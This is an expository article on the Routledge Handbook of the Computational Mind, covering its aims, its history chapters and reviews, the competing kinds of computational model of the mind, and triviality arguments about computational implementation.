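# The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind, edited by Mark Sprevak and Matteo Colombo

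## The handbook: its aims, contents and reception

*The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind* (2019) is a collection of thirty-five chapters by philosophers and scientists on whether minds compute and what it would mean if they did. Its editors are the philosophers Mark Sprevak, of the University of Edinburgh, and Matteo Colombo, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The e-book appeared on 13 September 2018 and the paperback on 18 December 2020. The copyright year is 2019, so later authors cite the book as either 2018 or 2019.

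The chapters fall into four parts: seven on the history and future of computational approaches, five on types of computing, thirteen on foundations and challenges, and ten on applications. Routledge markets the handbook as the first philosophical collection of its kind. The publisher names students and researchers in the philosophy of mind, philosophy of psychology and philosophy of science as the main readers, and expects some interest from psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists.

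### Computation, algorithm and representation

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system, or that mental processes such as seeing, remembering and reasoning are computations. Adding two numbers on paper is a simple example of a computation. To add 47 and 38, a child adds the 7 and the 8, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds the 4, the 3 and the carried 1 and writes down 8. The child computes the sum by following an algorithm, which Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, define as a mathematical procedure guaranteed to solve every instance of a general problem. The same steps give the right sum for any two whole numbers.

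The marks on the paper are representations. A representation is a state that stands for something, called its content, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. If the two numbers stand for the prices of two items in a shop, but the second item actually costs 39, the child has added correctly but has the wrong total for the bill.

A child can carry out the steps without thinking about prices, and a pocket calculator gets the same answer by purely electrical means. Much of the theory's appeal is that it makes reasoning by a physical thing less mysterious. If a device can get from sensible inputs to sensible outputs by responding only to the shapes of marks or to voltages, perhaps a brain can too. Colombo and Piccinini list the theory's help with the mind-body problem among the main reasons to believe it.

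The example has limits, because some theorists think that the brain computes in ways quite unlike the rearranging of written symbols, and some think that it computes without representing anything. The theory also differs from a computational model, which describes a mental or neural process as a computation, usually one that a computer can run. Meteorologists run computational models of storms without supposing that storms compute, and a psychologist could likewise use a computational model of memory without supposing that remembering is computation.

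There is also no single agreed version of the theory. *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo's (2026) entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a cluster of positions that share the idea that the mind is somehow computational. Their defenders disagree about which kinds of computation best explain human abilities, and about how a computational model relates to a physical description of the system it models.

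### What the editors set out to do

Sprevak and Colombo open the book with a five-page introduction, and they explained its purpose to a wider audience in a January 2019 blog post, *The Computational Mind*. They wanted the book to inform readers about the achievements and difficulties of computational approaches, and to be used for teaching graduate courses, from philosophy of mind to computer science. They also wanted it to be a "time capsule" of current trends, recording where researchers had departed from older treatments of the subject and where they had continued them. This last aim is unusual for a reference work, because it makes the book's eventual ageing part of its purpose.

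The largest change Colombo and Sprevak record is in the number of approaches. In 1975 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor could treat a single version of the theory as the only one worth taking seriously, the "only one game in town" in the editors' phrase. On Fodor's version, thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner language, and Colombo quotes his slogan that there is "no computation without representation". By 2018 there were many approaches, and the editors see researchers moving towards pluralism about computational models, the view that people who study the mind will do best with many theories, models, methods and sources of evidence from different fields. They add that it is no longer useful to sort researchers by whether they think the mind works with or without representations, whether reasoning follows logic or probability, or whether knowledge is innate or learned.

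Pluralism in this sense is partly a description of how researchers work and partly a recommendation, and the description does not establish the recommendation. Researchers may be using many models only because nobody has yet found the right one, in which case the variety would be temporary. The abstract of the introduction contains a stronger thesis, which the editors attribute to several views called pluralism. It holds that the plurality of approaches is an essential feature of scientific inquiry into the mind. If that is correct, the variety will last, but whether it is correct depends on what the different models are for.

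Colombo and Sprevak also think that writers on the computational mind are following the rest of the philosophy of science. Philosophers now ask what a model explains, what mechanism it describes, how much idealization and approximation is acceptable, and how values and social structures affect the goals of research. They spend less time on metaphysical questions about the mind, such as what a mental state ultimately is. The table of contents only partly supports this view, since more than a third of the chapters deal with foundations, and some of these ask traditional questions, such as what makes a physical object a computer and whether a computing system could be conscious.

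The remaining trend is technological. A massive increase in computing power led to advances in machine learning and brain simulation, which inspired models of the brain based on statistical inference, learning from reward, and deep learning (the training of artificial neural networks with many layers). The editors cautioned in January 2019 that nobody had yet worked out how to simulate general human intelligence on a computer. This caution has dated more than anything else in the post. In June 2026 Colombo began his encyclopedia entry by listing the success of artificial systems at certain learning, reasoning and language tasks as one of the supports for the theory.

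### The history in Part 1

Colombo and Piccinini think that standard histories of the subject distort and oversimplify what happened, and the chapters of Part 1 supply much of the evidence. These histories begin in the middle of the twentieth century, when behaviourism, the doctrine that psychologists should study only observable behaviour, dominated American psychology. Engineers then built the electronic digital computer, which inspired a "cognitive revolution" in the 1950s that made the inner workings of the mind a respectable topic again.

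Alistair Isaac traces the history back to Descartes. According to his abstract, the modern theory joins two ideas with separate histories: that reasoning breaks down into simple formal steps, and that a physical system can carry out those steps. Colombo and Piccinini, who draw on his chapter, show how wide the gap between the two ideas could be. Thomas Hobbes said in the seventeenth century that thinking is a kind of addition and subtraction. Leibniz took up the idea and designed a general reasoning device that would recombine simple symbols by rule, but real mechanisms did not always follow the rules and often produced errors. A more reliable method came from weaving. In the Jacquard loom, the pattern of holes in a punched card controls the machine's operation, and a linked set of cards amounts to a stored program. Charles Babbage borrowed the cards for his Analytical Engine, a design for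 a programmable calculating machine.

Doubts about what such machines could do are just as old. Descartes held that mechanism alone could never produce genuinely novel behaviour. Ada Lovelace, Babbage's friend and collaborator, wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. According to Isaac, Descartes relied on an intuitive sense of the limits of material interaction, while Lovelace reached her similar conclusion from her experience of writing programs.

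Alan Turing defined computation precisely in 1936 by describing an idealized machine that manipulates a finite set of symbols by a finite set of rules. He argued that anything a person can compute by following an algorithm can also be computed by some machine of this kind. He also showed that a single "universal" machine can do what any of the others can if it has their rules on its tape as a program. Colombo and Piccinini stress that this does not mean people think the way these machines operate, since a machine can mimic reasoning without showing how humans reason. They do not find the claim that people do think this way clearly stated in Leibniz, Babbage or Turing's 1936 paper, though Hobbes may be an exception.

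On their account, Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematically gifted young scientist, were the first to connect Turing's machines explicitly with the mind, in a 1943 paper. A typical neuron sends either a full signal or none. McCulloch and Pitts therefore wrote 1 for a signal and 0 for silence, and showed that, with enough simplification, small circuits of neurons perform logical operations. For instance, a neuron that fires only when two others are both firing computes AND. McCulloch and Pitts conjectured that networks of such units could serve as the control device of a Turing machine, and Stephen Kleene proved this in 1956.

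Contrary to the usual story, a theory of the brain helped shape the digital computer before the computer became a model for the mind. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's method for designing neural networks to describe the architecture of a digital computer, with its central processor, control unit and memory.

Two chapters deal with cybernetics, the movement that grew up around this work. Its practitioners studied systems that regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does, and applied the same ideas to animals and machines. Tara Abraham follows the movement from the 1940s to the 1960s, across fields from control theory to psychiatry, and describes its complicated relations with computational theories of mind. She cites a 1945 letter in which Norbert Wiener, a founder of the movement, reports on a meeting where von Neumann spoke about computing machines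 and McCulloch about the brain. Wiener wrote that by the end everyone present was convinced that the engineering and the neurology were essentially one subject.

Joe Dewhurst writes about British cybernetics, particularly the work of Grey Walter and Ross Ashby. Ashby's central concept was homeostasis, the process by which a system keeps something such as its temperature within safe bounds. According to Dewhurst, the British cyberneticists combined computational principles with embodied models, in which the body matters to how the system works. He thinks their example could ease a current dispute between researchers who explain the mind by computation and those who explain it by the activity of a living body in its surroundings. In a separate paper, *Cybernetics, Computationalism, and Enactivism*, he argues that both camps descend from the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s.

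Kenneth Aizawa examines the 1956 Symposium on Information Theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which many people treat as the birth of cognitive science. He rereads three of its papers: George Miller's on human memory and the storage of information, Noam Chomsky's on three models for the description of language, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's on the Logic Theory Machine, their program for proving theorems in logic. Aizawa finds that the four researchers were working on relatively narrow projects and showed little concern with a "computational theory of mind" at the time. Other people incorporated these projects into that theory only in later years.

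Aizawa's finding rests on a small sample of three papers and concerns what their authors were doing in 1956. It does not show that nobody then held a computational view of the mind, since McCulloch and Pitts had published theirs in 1943. Still, the chapters together make the simple version of the story hard to defend, because the idea was in print before the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer was finished in 1945, and some of the papers that historians honour as its founding documents were about something else.

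The other chapters of Part 1 deal less directly with origins. Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland describe how Turing's universal machine became a physical object and how the newspapers reacted to it. Cameron Buckner and James Garson survey connectionism, the modelling of the mind with networks of simple connected units. Murray Shanahan discusses the philosophical problems that future advances in artificial intelligence may raise.

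After the historical chapters, Part 2 sets out the main kinds of model, from classical ones that manipulate symbols to proposals that the brain works by predicting its own input. Part 3 opens with Sprevak's chapter on triviality arguments, which are meant to show that on some theories almost any object performs almost any computation. Later in Part 3, Daniel Hutto and three colleagues reject the computational theory outright. The chapters in Part 4 apply computational ideas to particular subjects, including vision, emotion, psychiatric illness and the behaviour of groups.

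### Reviews and later use

The reviewers liked the book. Downey (2020), in the *BJPS Review of Books*, judged it against the editors' three aims and wrote that it "succeeds on all three fronts, and then some". He praised the chapters as succinct and easy to digest, and was struck by how well the editors had coordinated them and how little they overlap. He called Part 1 a useful corrective to "Whig history", in which the past leads smoothly and almost inevitably to the present, and was especially pleased to see the cyberneticists get the recognition they deserve. Part 2 left him inclined to agree with the editors about pluralism, because many of the differences between the frameworks seemed to him to reflect the interests and goals of particular groups of researchers.

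Downey raises no sustained objection to any chapter or to the selection as a whole, and in places he defends the theory as much as he assesses the book. Critics often say that people always compare the mind to the leading technology of their day, most recently the computer. Downey replies that the depth of the empirical work in Part 4 is a strong rejoinder, and that he can see no rival of comparable scope. This is a fair answer to the charge that the comparison is shallow, but a weaker one to the charge that it is false, because a model can be very fruitful without being literally true of what it models. Downey does concede that the theory is open to criticism.

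All but one of the ten chapters in Part 4 discuss predictive processing, the proposal that the brain works by reducing the gap between the input it expects and the input it gets. Downey sensed "rampant optimism" that this framework would unite the sciences of the mind as Darwin's theory had united biology. The "time capsule" preserves that hope along with the editors' pluralism, which is in some tension with it.

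Philip Corlett, a psychiatry researcher at Yale, reviewed the handbook for the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2019. He uses computational models every day and expected reading the book to feel somewhat like work, but it left him "inspired and eager to learn more". He valued the reminder that current debates, such as the one between deep reinforcement learning and symbolic approaches to artificial intelligence, grew out of much older ones. He also welcomed the editors' pluralism, which he took as permission for scientists to pick whichever method suits a given problem. Like Downey, he had no real complaint about the book. His cautions concerned his own field, computational psychiatry, where he thought enthusiasm should be tempered by an understanding of what a computational theory commits one to.

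Routledge reprints part of Corlett's review on the handbook's web page. It omits his joke that computational psychiatry has more reviews than data papers. It also omits his advice to be wary of computationalism, but keeps the next sentence, which commends the book for treating computational psychiatry as "a tool rather than a doctrine". The other quotations on the page are endorsements from the philosopher Michael Wheeler and two computational neuroscientists, Sam Gershman and Peter Dayan. Dayan predicts that the book will be the foundation of "myriad university courses". These endorsements deserve less weight than a review, because publishers gather them to help sell a book.

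The price cannot have helped with that. Downey lists the hardback at £190, and Jakub Szymanik, who co-wrote the chapter on tractability, called it "insanely expensive" in a post announcing the book. He pointed readers to electronic copies, individual chapters available through most university libraries, and a cheap paperback due in eighteen months. The paperback came out twenty-seven months after the e-book.

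Later writers have mainly referred readers to the handbook for surveys of particular topics. In his 2026 entry, Colombo cites Isaac's chapter for the early history and Sprevak's when he explains that the theory risks becoming trivial, because on some accounts even walls and buckets of water compute. Colombo and Piccinini rely on Isaac and Abraham for much of the historical part of their short introduction in the Cambridge Elements series. PhilPapers' linked bibliography for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the computational theory of mind includes the chapter by Buckner and Garson.

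These are prominent places, but the people citing the handbook there also worked on it. Colombo is one of its editors, Gualtiero Piccinini co-wrote its chapter on implementation, and Michael Rescorla, the author of the Stanford article, wrote its chapter on motor control. Their citations show that the people who made the handbook regard it as a standard reference, but are weaker evidence that others do. The same goes for an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired that listed the handbook as its related book, since the guests were Sprevak and another contributor, Mazviita Chirimuuta. They discussed, among other topics, whether computations are descriptions that scientists apply to the brain, and how much of what the brain does is computation.

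## The kinds of computational model and whether they compete

Part 2 of the handbook has five chapters, each on a different kind of model. In classical models, thinking is the step-by-step manipulation of language-like symbols. Connectionist models are networks of simple units whose connections change in strength as the network learns. Dynamical models are equations for how a system changes over time, and the system often includes the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. In probabilistic models, the mind weighs evidence by the rules of probability. Prediction error minimization, also called predictive processing, is the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input.

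The editors' pluralism about models depends on how these five are related. Models can differ without competing, as a street map and a weather map of the same city do. But if two models imply incompatible answers to the same question, at most one is right.

### Classical models

Richard Samuels, in *Classical Computational Models*, identifies four features of a classical model. It is symbolic, with basic symbols that stand for things and rules of grammar for combining them into complex ones. It is algorithmic, because precise step-by-step instructions determine what happens to the symbols. It is formal, because the instructions use only the symbols' shape and arrangement, not their meaning. And it is interpretable, because someone who knows what the symbols mean can understand the whole process as a series of meaningful steps.

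The child who adds 47 and 38 on paper meets all four conditions. The digits stand for numbers, the child follows a fixed procedure, the procedure depends only on which digits are in which columns, and the result makes sense as a sum. Samuels points out that switching from Arabic to Roman numerals would usually require a different algorithm. Anyone who models a mental process in this way therefore has to specify the form of the mind's symbols as well as the rules.

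Samuels thinks it is misleading to describe classical modellers as treating the mind as a Turing machine, though critics and defenders often do. A Turing machine has an infinite memory without addresses, performs one operation at a time, and never has more than one possible next step. In classical models, human memory is finite and almost always has an address for each item. The models can also include parallel processes and chance.

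Using a classical model also does not commit anyone to the view that the mind is literally a symbol system. Perhaps only some parts of the mind work with symbols. Or perhaps none do, and the models are still explanatory at some level of detail, just as neuroscientists use circuit theory without believing that neurons are electrical circuits. This makes it easier for different models to coexist, but partly because modellers who take this view claim less.

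The oldest attraction of classical models is that they explain reasoning without an inner interpreter. One belief seems to lead to another because of what they mean. If something in the head had to read those meanings, it would need its own intelligence, which would have to be explained in turn. Logicians showed how to avoid this problem by using rules that respond only to the form of sentences. One such rule derives "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", and it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Samuels adds that a classical modeller can break such processes down into operations that require no intelligence.

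The grammar of the symbols gives classical models two further virtues. Thought is productive, meaning that people can think a great many thoughts they have never had before. A finite stock of symbols, with rules for combining them, can generate an unlimited number of thoughts. Thought also seems to be systematic. As far as anyone knows, anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". The two sentences have the same parts and structure, so a classical model that can produce one can produce the other. Samuels leaves open whether other kinds of model share these virtues.

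Samuels also discusses several criticisms of classicism. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese correctly answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for matching symbols. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Samuels replies that classicists do not usually say it is, since many of them think that symbols get their meaning from something else, such as causal links to the environment. Other critics cite Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and argue that people can see these truths. Samuels answers that this argument assumes highly idealized human powers, and that even if it succeeded, most human capacities could still be modelled classically.

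He takes the frame problem more seriously. A person making a plan somehow picks out the relevant beliefs without checking all the others, which would take too long. Relevance seems to depend on everything else the person believes and wants, and many researchers doubt that formal rules can capture it. Colombo adds the biological objection that neural computations do not seem to use language-like symbols.

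### Networks and dynamical systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains how a simple network operates. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight, or strength, of its connection and adds up the results. For example, a unit that receives signals of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 0.8 and −0.4 gets a total of 0.6. The unit usually adjusts this total, say by setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold, and then passes it on. In backpropagation, the most common training method, the programmer compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This is typically repeated hundreds of thousands of times.

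A well-known example is the network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to give the past tense of English verbs. They trained it first on a set with many irregular verbs, then on a set of 460 that were mostly regular. After about 200 rounds of training, the network had learned all 460, and it did fairly well on verbs that were not in its training set. During training it produced forms such as "broked", much as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that it handled some new regular verbs badly, which they took as a sign that networks are poor at general rules.

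These networks leave out much of the brain, including the different types of neuron and the effects of hormones. It is also unclear whether the brain has the backward connections that backpropagation would need. In the handbook's chapter on connectionist models, Catherine Stinson gives a reason not to worry too much about such omissions. She argues that the models approximate generic mechanisms, or kinds of mechanism at work in the brain, and that modellers do not use them to work out what a specific structure is doing. She says the builders of classical programs start with a behaviour and devise rules to produce it, while connectionists explore what brain-like materials can do. Her argument justifies leaving out detail, but it would not justify using a learning method that no brain uses. Researchers have since devised more biologically plausible methods that approximate backpropagation.

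Some supporters of dynamical models reject computation altogether. Frank Faries and Anthony Chemero think that this quarrel comes from theorists' commitment to "-isms", and that the two approaches are at least complementary. They propose a broader framework, dynamical information processing, that allows both kinds of explanation. Carlos Zednik's *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011) gives their view some independent support. It examines three prominent cases and finds that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, as computational and connectionist ones do, though these mechanisms are far more complex and distributed than usual. Philosophers had mostly thought that dynamical models explain behaviour by bringing it under a general law, as astronomers explain the path of a planet, and Zednik's finding allows that other dynamical models may do so.

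### Probability and prediction error

David Danks surveys probabilistic models and their strengths and pitfalls. Researchers have applied these models widely. Tom Griffiths, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists uses in word learning, motor control, speech perception and understanding other minds.

Word learning shows how they work. A child sees a teacher point to three dogs and say "dog" each time. The word could also mean "animal", but the child doesn't conclude that. Samuels describes a principle that Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum used to explain why, which is to prefer the smallest category that fits the examples. Probability supports this preference. Suppose there are 10 dogs among 100 animals, and the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word applies to. If the word means "dog", the chance of those three picks is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand.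 If it means "animal", the chance is one in a million, so the examples favour "dog" by a thousand to one.

Probabilistic and classical models overlap. Samuels notes that some probabilistic models use structured, language-like hypotheses, and that some of the researchers who build them now speak of a probabilistic "language of thought". He counts these models as classical, though the researchers are not committed to the classical theory of mind.

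Jakob Hohwy uses prediction error minimization to explain how the brain can work out what causes its sensory signals when it has only those signals to learn from. He proposes that the brain predicts its input at many levels at once and uses the errors to improve its predictions, which amounts to probabilistic inference about the causes. He extends the idea to action and links it to the free energy principle, a very general account of what it takes for a living thing to persist.

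Hohwy's post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?* defends the ambitious idea that minimizing prediction error explains everything about the mind. It begins with the most obvious objection, which is that if the brain only works to avoid surprise, people should look for a dark room and stay there. Supporters of the free energy principle usually reply that an organism expects to remain in the states that keep it alive, so growing hungry in the dark would itself produce errors. This reply saves the theory by counting needs and goals as expectations, a step that many people who accept that prediction plays a part in perception would not take.

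An invented example shows how closely the different kinds of model can agree. Someone reaches for a cup in poor light. She expects it to be 10 centimetres from the edge of the table, with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1, but it looks as if it is at 14, with a variance of 3. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says to weight each figure by one divided by its variance:

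(10 × 1 + 14 × 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 11

A prediction-error model starts from the expected position and corrects it by a fraction of the error. The error is 4 and the right weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 1/4, so the estimate is 10 + 1/4 × 4, which is again 11. Other kinds of model can describe the same process. A programmer could write either calculation as a classical program, and a dynamical modeller could write an equation in which the estimate rises from 10 and settles at 11, where the pulls of the expectation and the senses balance.

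### When models conflict

In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, provided a way to sort out such cases by distinguishing three levels at which a researcher can describe a system. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps that lead from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical organization that carries out those steps.

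In the cup example, Bayes' rule belongs at the computational level because it gives the right estimate and explains why it is right, but it leaves open how the brain arrives at that estimate. At the algorithmic level, the brain might correct its estimate in a single step or drift gradually, and an experimenter could in principle tell which. If the brain drifts towards 11 in steps, its estimate might be 10.4 after the first step and 10.64 after the second, so a person forced to reach early would miss in a predictable direction. Changing the light would test whether the brain follows Bayes' rule at all. If the variance of what she sees rises from 3 to 7, Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1/8 and an estimate of 10.5. A brain that always used a weight of 1/4 would still arrive at 11, so it would match Bayes' rule only when the variance was 3.

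This suggests a test for pluralism. Two models can both be right if they describe a process at different levels or concern different capacities. They conflict when they give incompatible accounts of the same process at the same level. Samuels places classical models at the algorithmic level and most probabilistic models at the computational level, so the two kinds often don't conflict.

Classical and connectionist models are harder to reconcile, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two camps. "Implementational" connectionists hold that the brain is a network that carries out symbol processing, so both kinds of model are correct at their own levels. "Radical" connectionists hold that symbol processing was a bad guess about how the mind works. If they are right, classical models of the same abilities are wrong. Hybrid networks, which have some features of symbol processing,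 complicate the choice, and whether the brain uses symbols may turn out to be a matter of degree.

Downey argues that many differences between the frameworks reflect researchers' interests. This is plausible where the groups work at different levels, but it does not fit the argument over past tenses, where both sides wanted to know how children produce the forms and disagreed about the answer. Models at different levels can also conflict. Colombo describes hypotheses about the problem, the procedure and the physical mechanism as constraining each other, so a discovery about neurons can count against a model that does not include them.

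### Motor control

Michael Rescorla's chapter in Part 4 describes a case where models may really conflict. He regards optimal feedback control as the most empirically successful theory of how people move. It says that the motor system estimates the state of the body by combining delayed and noisy sensations with a prediction of what its own commands will do. The motor system then issues the command with the lowest expected penalty, which might include penalties for missing the target and wasting effort. The theory explains why people correct some errors and ignore others. Someone reaching to touch a long horizontal rail will correct a hand that is too high but may let it drift sideways, because any point along the rail will do.

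The same framework helps explain adaptation, in which the motor system adjusts a mastered skill to compensate for a disturbance, such as glasses that shift the scene to one side. Rescorla argues that adaptation, like motor control itself, involves sophisticated computations on sensory information.

In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston argue instead that a motor command is a prediction of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem correct any deviation until the prediction comes true.

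The two theories may differ little at the computational level, since the movement that minimizes cost on one theory can be the movement the brain most expects on the other. They disagree about the signals that travel down to the spinal cord. If those signals specify predicted sensations and leave reflexes to produce the movement, they are not the cost-minimizing commands of optimal feedback control, at least in its usual form. Pluralism cannot dissolve this disagreement, but experiments on the signals could help to settle it.

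Researchers have not agreed on one theory. *From Modules to Movement*, a 2026 review of the motor system, compares optimal feedback control with dynamical approaches and with muscle synergy theory, which holds that the nervous system controls muscles in groups. The reviewers argue that all three rely, openly or not, on specialized computational modules. The theories could still conflict over what those modules do.

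### Schizophrenia and the fortunes of predictive processing

Stefan Brugger and Matthew Broome's chapter on schizophrenia uses two approaches side by side. One is reinforcement learning, in which a person or animal learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. The chemical messenger dopamine is central to signalling this difference, and people with schizophrenia have abnormalities in the dopamine system. Brugger and Broome consider whether an imbalance between learning to gain rewards and learning to avoid punishments could be connected with two common symptoms, apathy and lack of motivation.

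The other approach, predictive processing, has been applied especially to delusions. An influential idea is that delusions arise from prediction errors that occur when they should not, which make unimportant events seem to need explaining. The cup example roughly illustrates a related fault. If the weight were 3/4 instead of 1/4, a blurry glimpse would move the estimate from 10 to 13. The two approaches seem more complementary than competing, since they partly address different symptoms and both rely on prediction errors.

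Later work by Brugger and Broome has revised the theory or been more cautious about it. In standard predictive coding, the brain adjusts its predictions repeatedly until it reaches a best guess about reality. Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), including Brugger, suggest in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* that a modified version, hybrid predictive coding, offers a richer understanding of psychosis. Broeker and Broome raise a more basic doubt in *Can an algorithm become delusional?*, arguing that an information-processing approach might be misleading about mental illness and needs further refinement.

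Nearly every chapter in Part 4 discusses predictive processing, but some of their claims are more modest than the hopes of unification that Downey sensed. In *Computational approaches to social cognition*, John Michael and Miles MacLeod use Marr's three levels to assess theories of how people understand one another, and consider whether prediction error minimization could give that research structure and direction. The framework is still used, but it has not unified the sciences of the mind. Colombo's 2026 encyclopedia entry on the computational theory of mind does not mention predictive processing. The entry is short, so this is weak evidence of decline, but Colombo would have found it hard to leave out a theory that had unified those sciences.

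### Neural networks since 2018

The chapters on connectionism and artificial intelligence have aged faster than the others, though this isn't their authors' fault. Cameron Buckner and James Garson covered the early history of neural networks, their "Golden Age" and the debates of the time. Murray Shanahan described the division between symbolic and connectionist approaches to artificial intelligence, and technology companies that expected large profits from specialist systems in the short to medium term.

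Deep networks were already succeeding at many tasks in 2018. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) attributes their advantage over older connectionist models partly to their many layers, which build complex concepts out of simpler features, and partly to more varied components suited to particular tasks. Better training techniques, more data and faster computers made such networks practical. Large language models, deep networks trained on huge amounts of text, then changed the field. Shanahan writes on the *Deep Learning* page of his website that they perform impressive feats of abstraction even though they have no bodies and their grasp of common sense isn't directly grounded in interaction with the physical world. In 2026, Colombo cited successes of this kind among the support for the computational theory.

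Language models have made some older judgements about networks out of date. The Stanford entry still says there is a long way to go in training networks to process a language like English, which language models now do fluently. Samuels thought it far from obvious how a connectionist could explain learning from a single statement, as when a child is told that dolphins are mammals. A language model can use a new fact after one mention in a conversation, but it does so without changing its weights. This differs from the slow learning by which it was trained, and it may not be what happens in the child.

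Success at a task shows that such a network can produce the right outputs, but people may produce them differently, so success alone doesn't show that the network explains human thought. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later book, he argues that deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties if researchers configure and train them suitably. To support this claim, researchers need the kind of evidence that made the past-tense network interesting, such as signs that a network makes the same mistakes as people and learns things in the same order.

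The success of networks doesn't show that classical models were wrong, either. Colombo notes that there is now a large literature on symbolic and relational reasoning in modern neural networks, and that researchers are combining classical and connectionist ideas with evidence from neuroscience. If a network reasons well because it has learned to process symbols, the implementational connectionists are right about that network, and a classical model correctly describes it at the algorithmic level.

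## What makes a physical system a computer

A model of the mind at the algorithmic level can be correct only if the brain carries out the steps in the model. Philosophers call the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out "implementation". Mathematicians define computations exactly, as patterns of states with rules for getting from one state to the next, but their definitions don't specify what a physical system has to do to carry out a computation. A pocket calculator seems to carry out computations and a rock seems not to, although both are constantly changing.

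### The simple mapping account

Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in the 1960s, which Peter Godfrey-Smith later named the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if and only if some mapping f from the system's physical states to the computation's states preserves the computation's transitions. For every rule that leads from a state S to a state S′, if the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S, it then goes into a physical state s′ with f(s′) = S′.

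Several physical states can map to the same computational state. An engineer might count every voltage close to 5 volts as a 1 and every voltage close to 0 as a 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that theorists usually need such groupings because a physical description typically gives a system uncountably many states and a computation has far fewer.

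Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, a forerunner of his handbook chapter, explains that the account is attractive because it is clear and makes computing an objective matter, since whether a mapping exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. This matters because cognitive scientists hope to explain minds in terms that don't already assume minds, and they couldn't do so if what a brain computes depended on somebody's beliefs and interests.

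### The triviality argument

The trouble is that mappings are very easy to find. A triviality argument against the account runs as follows:

1. A system performs a computation whenever a suitable mapping exists.
2. For almost any system and almost any computation, a suitable mapping exists.
3. So almost everything performs almost every computation.
4. So the claim that the mind computes says nothing that distinguishes minds from anything else.

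The first premise is the simple mapping account. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why someone might believe the second. A rock warms in the morning sun from 10 degrees to 13, passing through states p1, p2, p3 and p4 at 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states by rule, and a simple one alternates between two states, A and B. If we group p1 with p3 as A, and p2 with p4 as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B and makes the same transitions as the automaton. On the simple mapping account, the rock has run the automaton.

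To match the rock to a different automaton, we only need to change the labels. If the automaton goes through states A, B, C, A, we label p1 and p4 as A, p2 as B and p3 as C. This works as long as the rock never returns to the same state, because a repeated state might need two different labels. Putnam, who turned against his own account in 1988, argued that ordinary objects never return to the same state because outside gravity and radiation are always changing them.

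The mapping covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done in other conditions. The rock warmed because of the sun. Had it been at 10 degrees in the evening, it would have cooled, so being in state p1 does not lead to p2. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, distinguishes an automaton from its trace, the series of states it goes through on one run. The rock matches a trace, but an automaton's rules also cover states it doesn't visit on that run. Similarly, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that matching one run of a machine to 3 × 3 = 9 is not enough to make it a multiplier. The machine must also be one that would have multiplied other numbers correctly.

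If the argument worked, scientists could no longer explain what a system does by the computation it performs. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop that sorts lists slowly because it uses selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Mergesort is faster, and its running time grows roughly with the length times its logarithm. For a list of 1,000 numbers, selection sort takes about a million steps and mergesort about ten thousand. But if everything implements every computation, the laptop is also running mergesort, so its use of selection sort no longer explains why it is slow.

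### The pail, the wall, the rock, and the clock and dial

Sprevak's chapter examines four triviality arguments, which differ considerably in strength. The weakest, which William Lycan published in 1981 and credited to Ian Hinckfuss, is about a pail of spring water standing in the sun, full of convection currents and breeding bacteria. So much happens in the water at the microscopic level that it might by chance run a human program for a short time. The argument shows at most that this could happen. Williams reports in *Implementation and Interpretation* (2023) that Sprevak doubts whether it shows triviality at all, since nobody has given a reason to think that the pail actually runs such a program.

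John Searle made the bolder claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A wall contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, all moving, so he argued that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle did not say how to find the pattern, and a sceptic could fairly ask him to produce it.

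Putnam's rock example satisfies that request, because grouping the rock's states is a recipe for producing the mapping. The recipe works for any automaton without inputs or outputs and any object open to outside influences. Some critics reply that p1 and p3 have too little in common to count as one state. Sprevak accepts such groupings in general, since one computational state of an ordinary PC also corresponds to many different electrical signals in different places. The more serious weakness is that Putnam's recipe covers only what the rock actually did.

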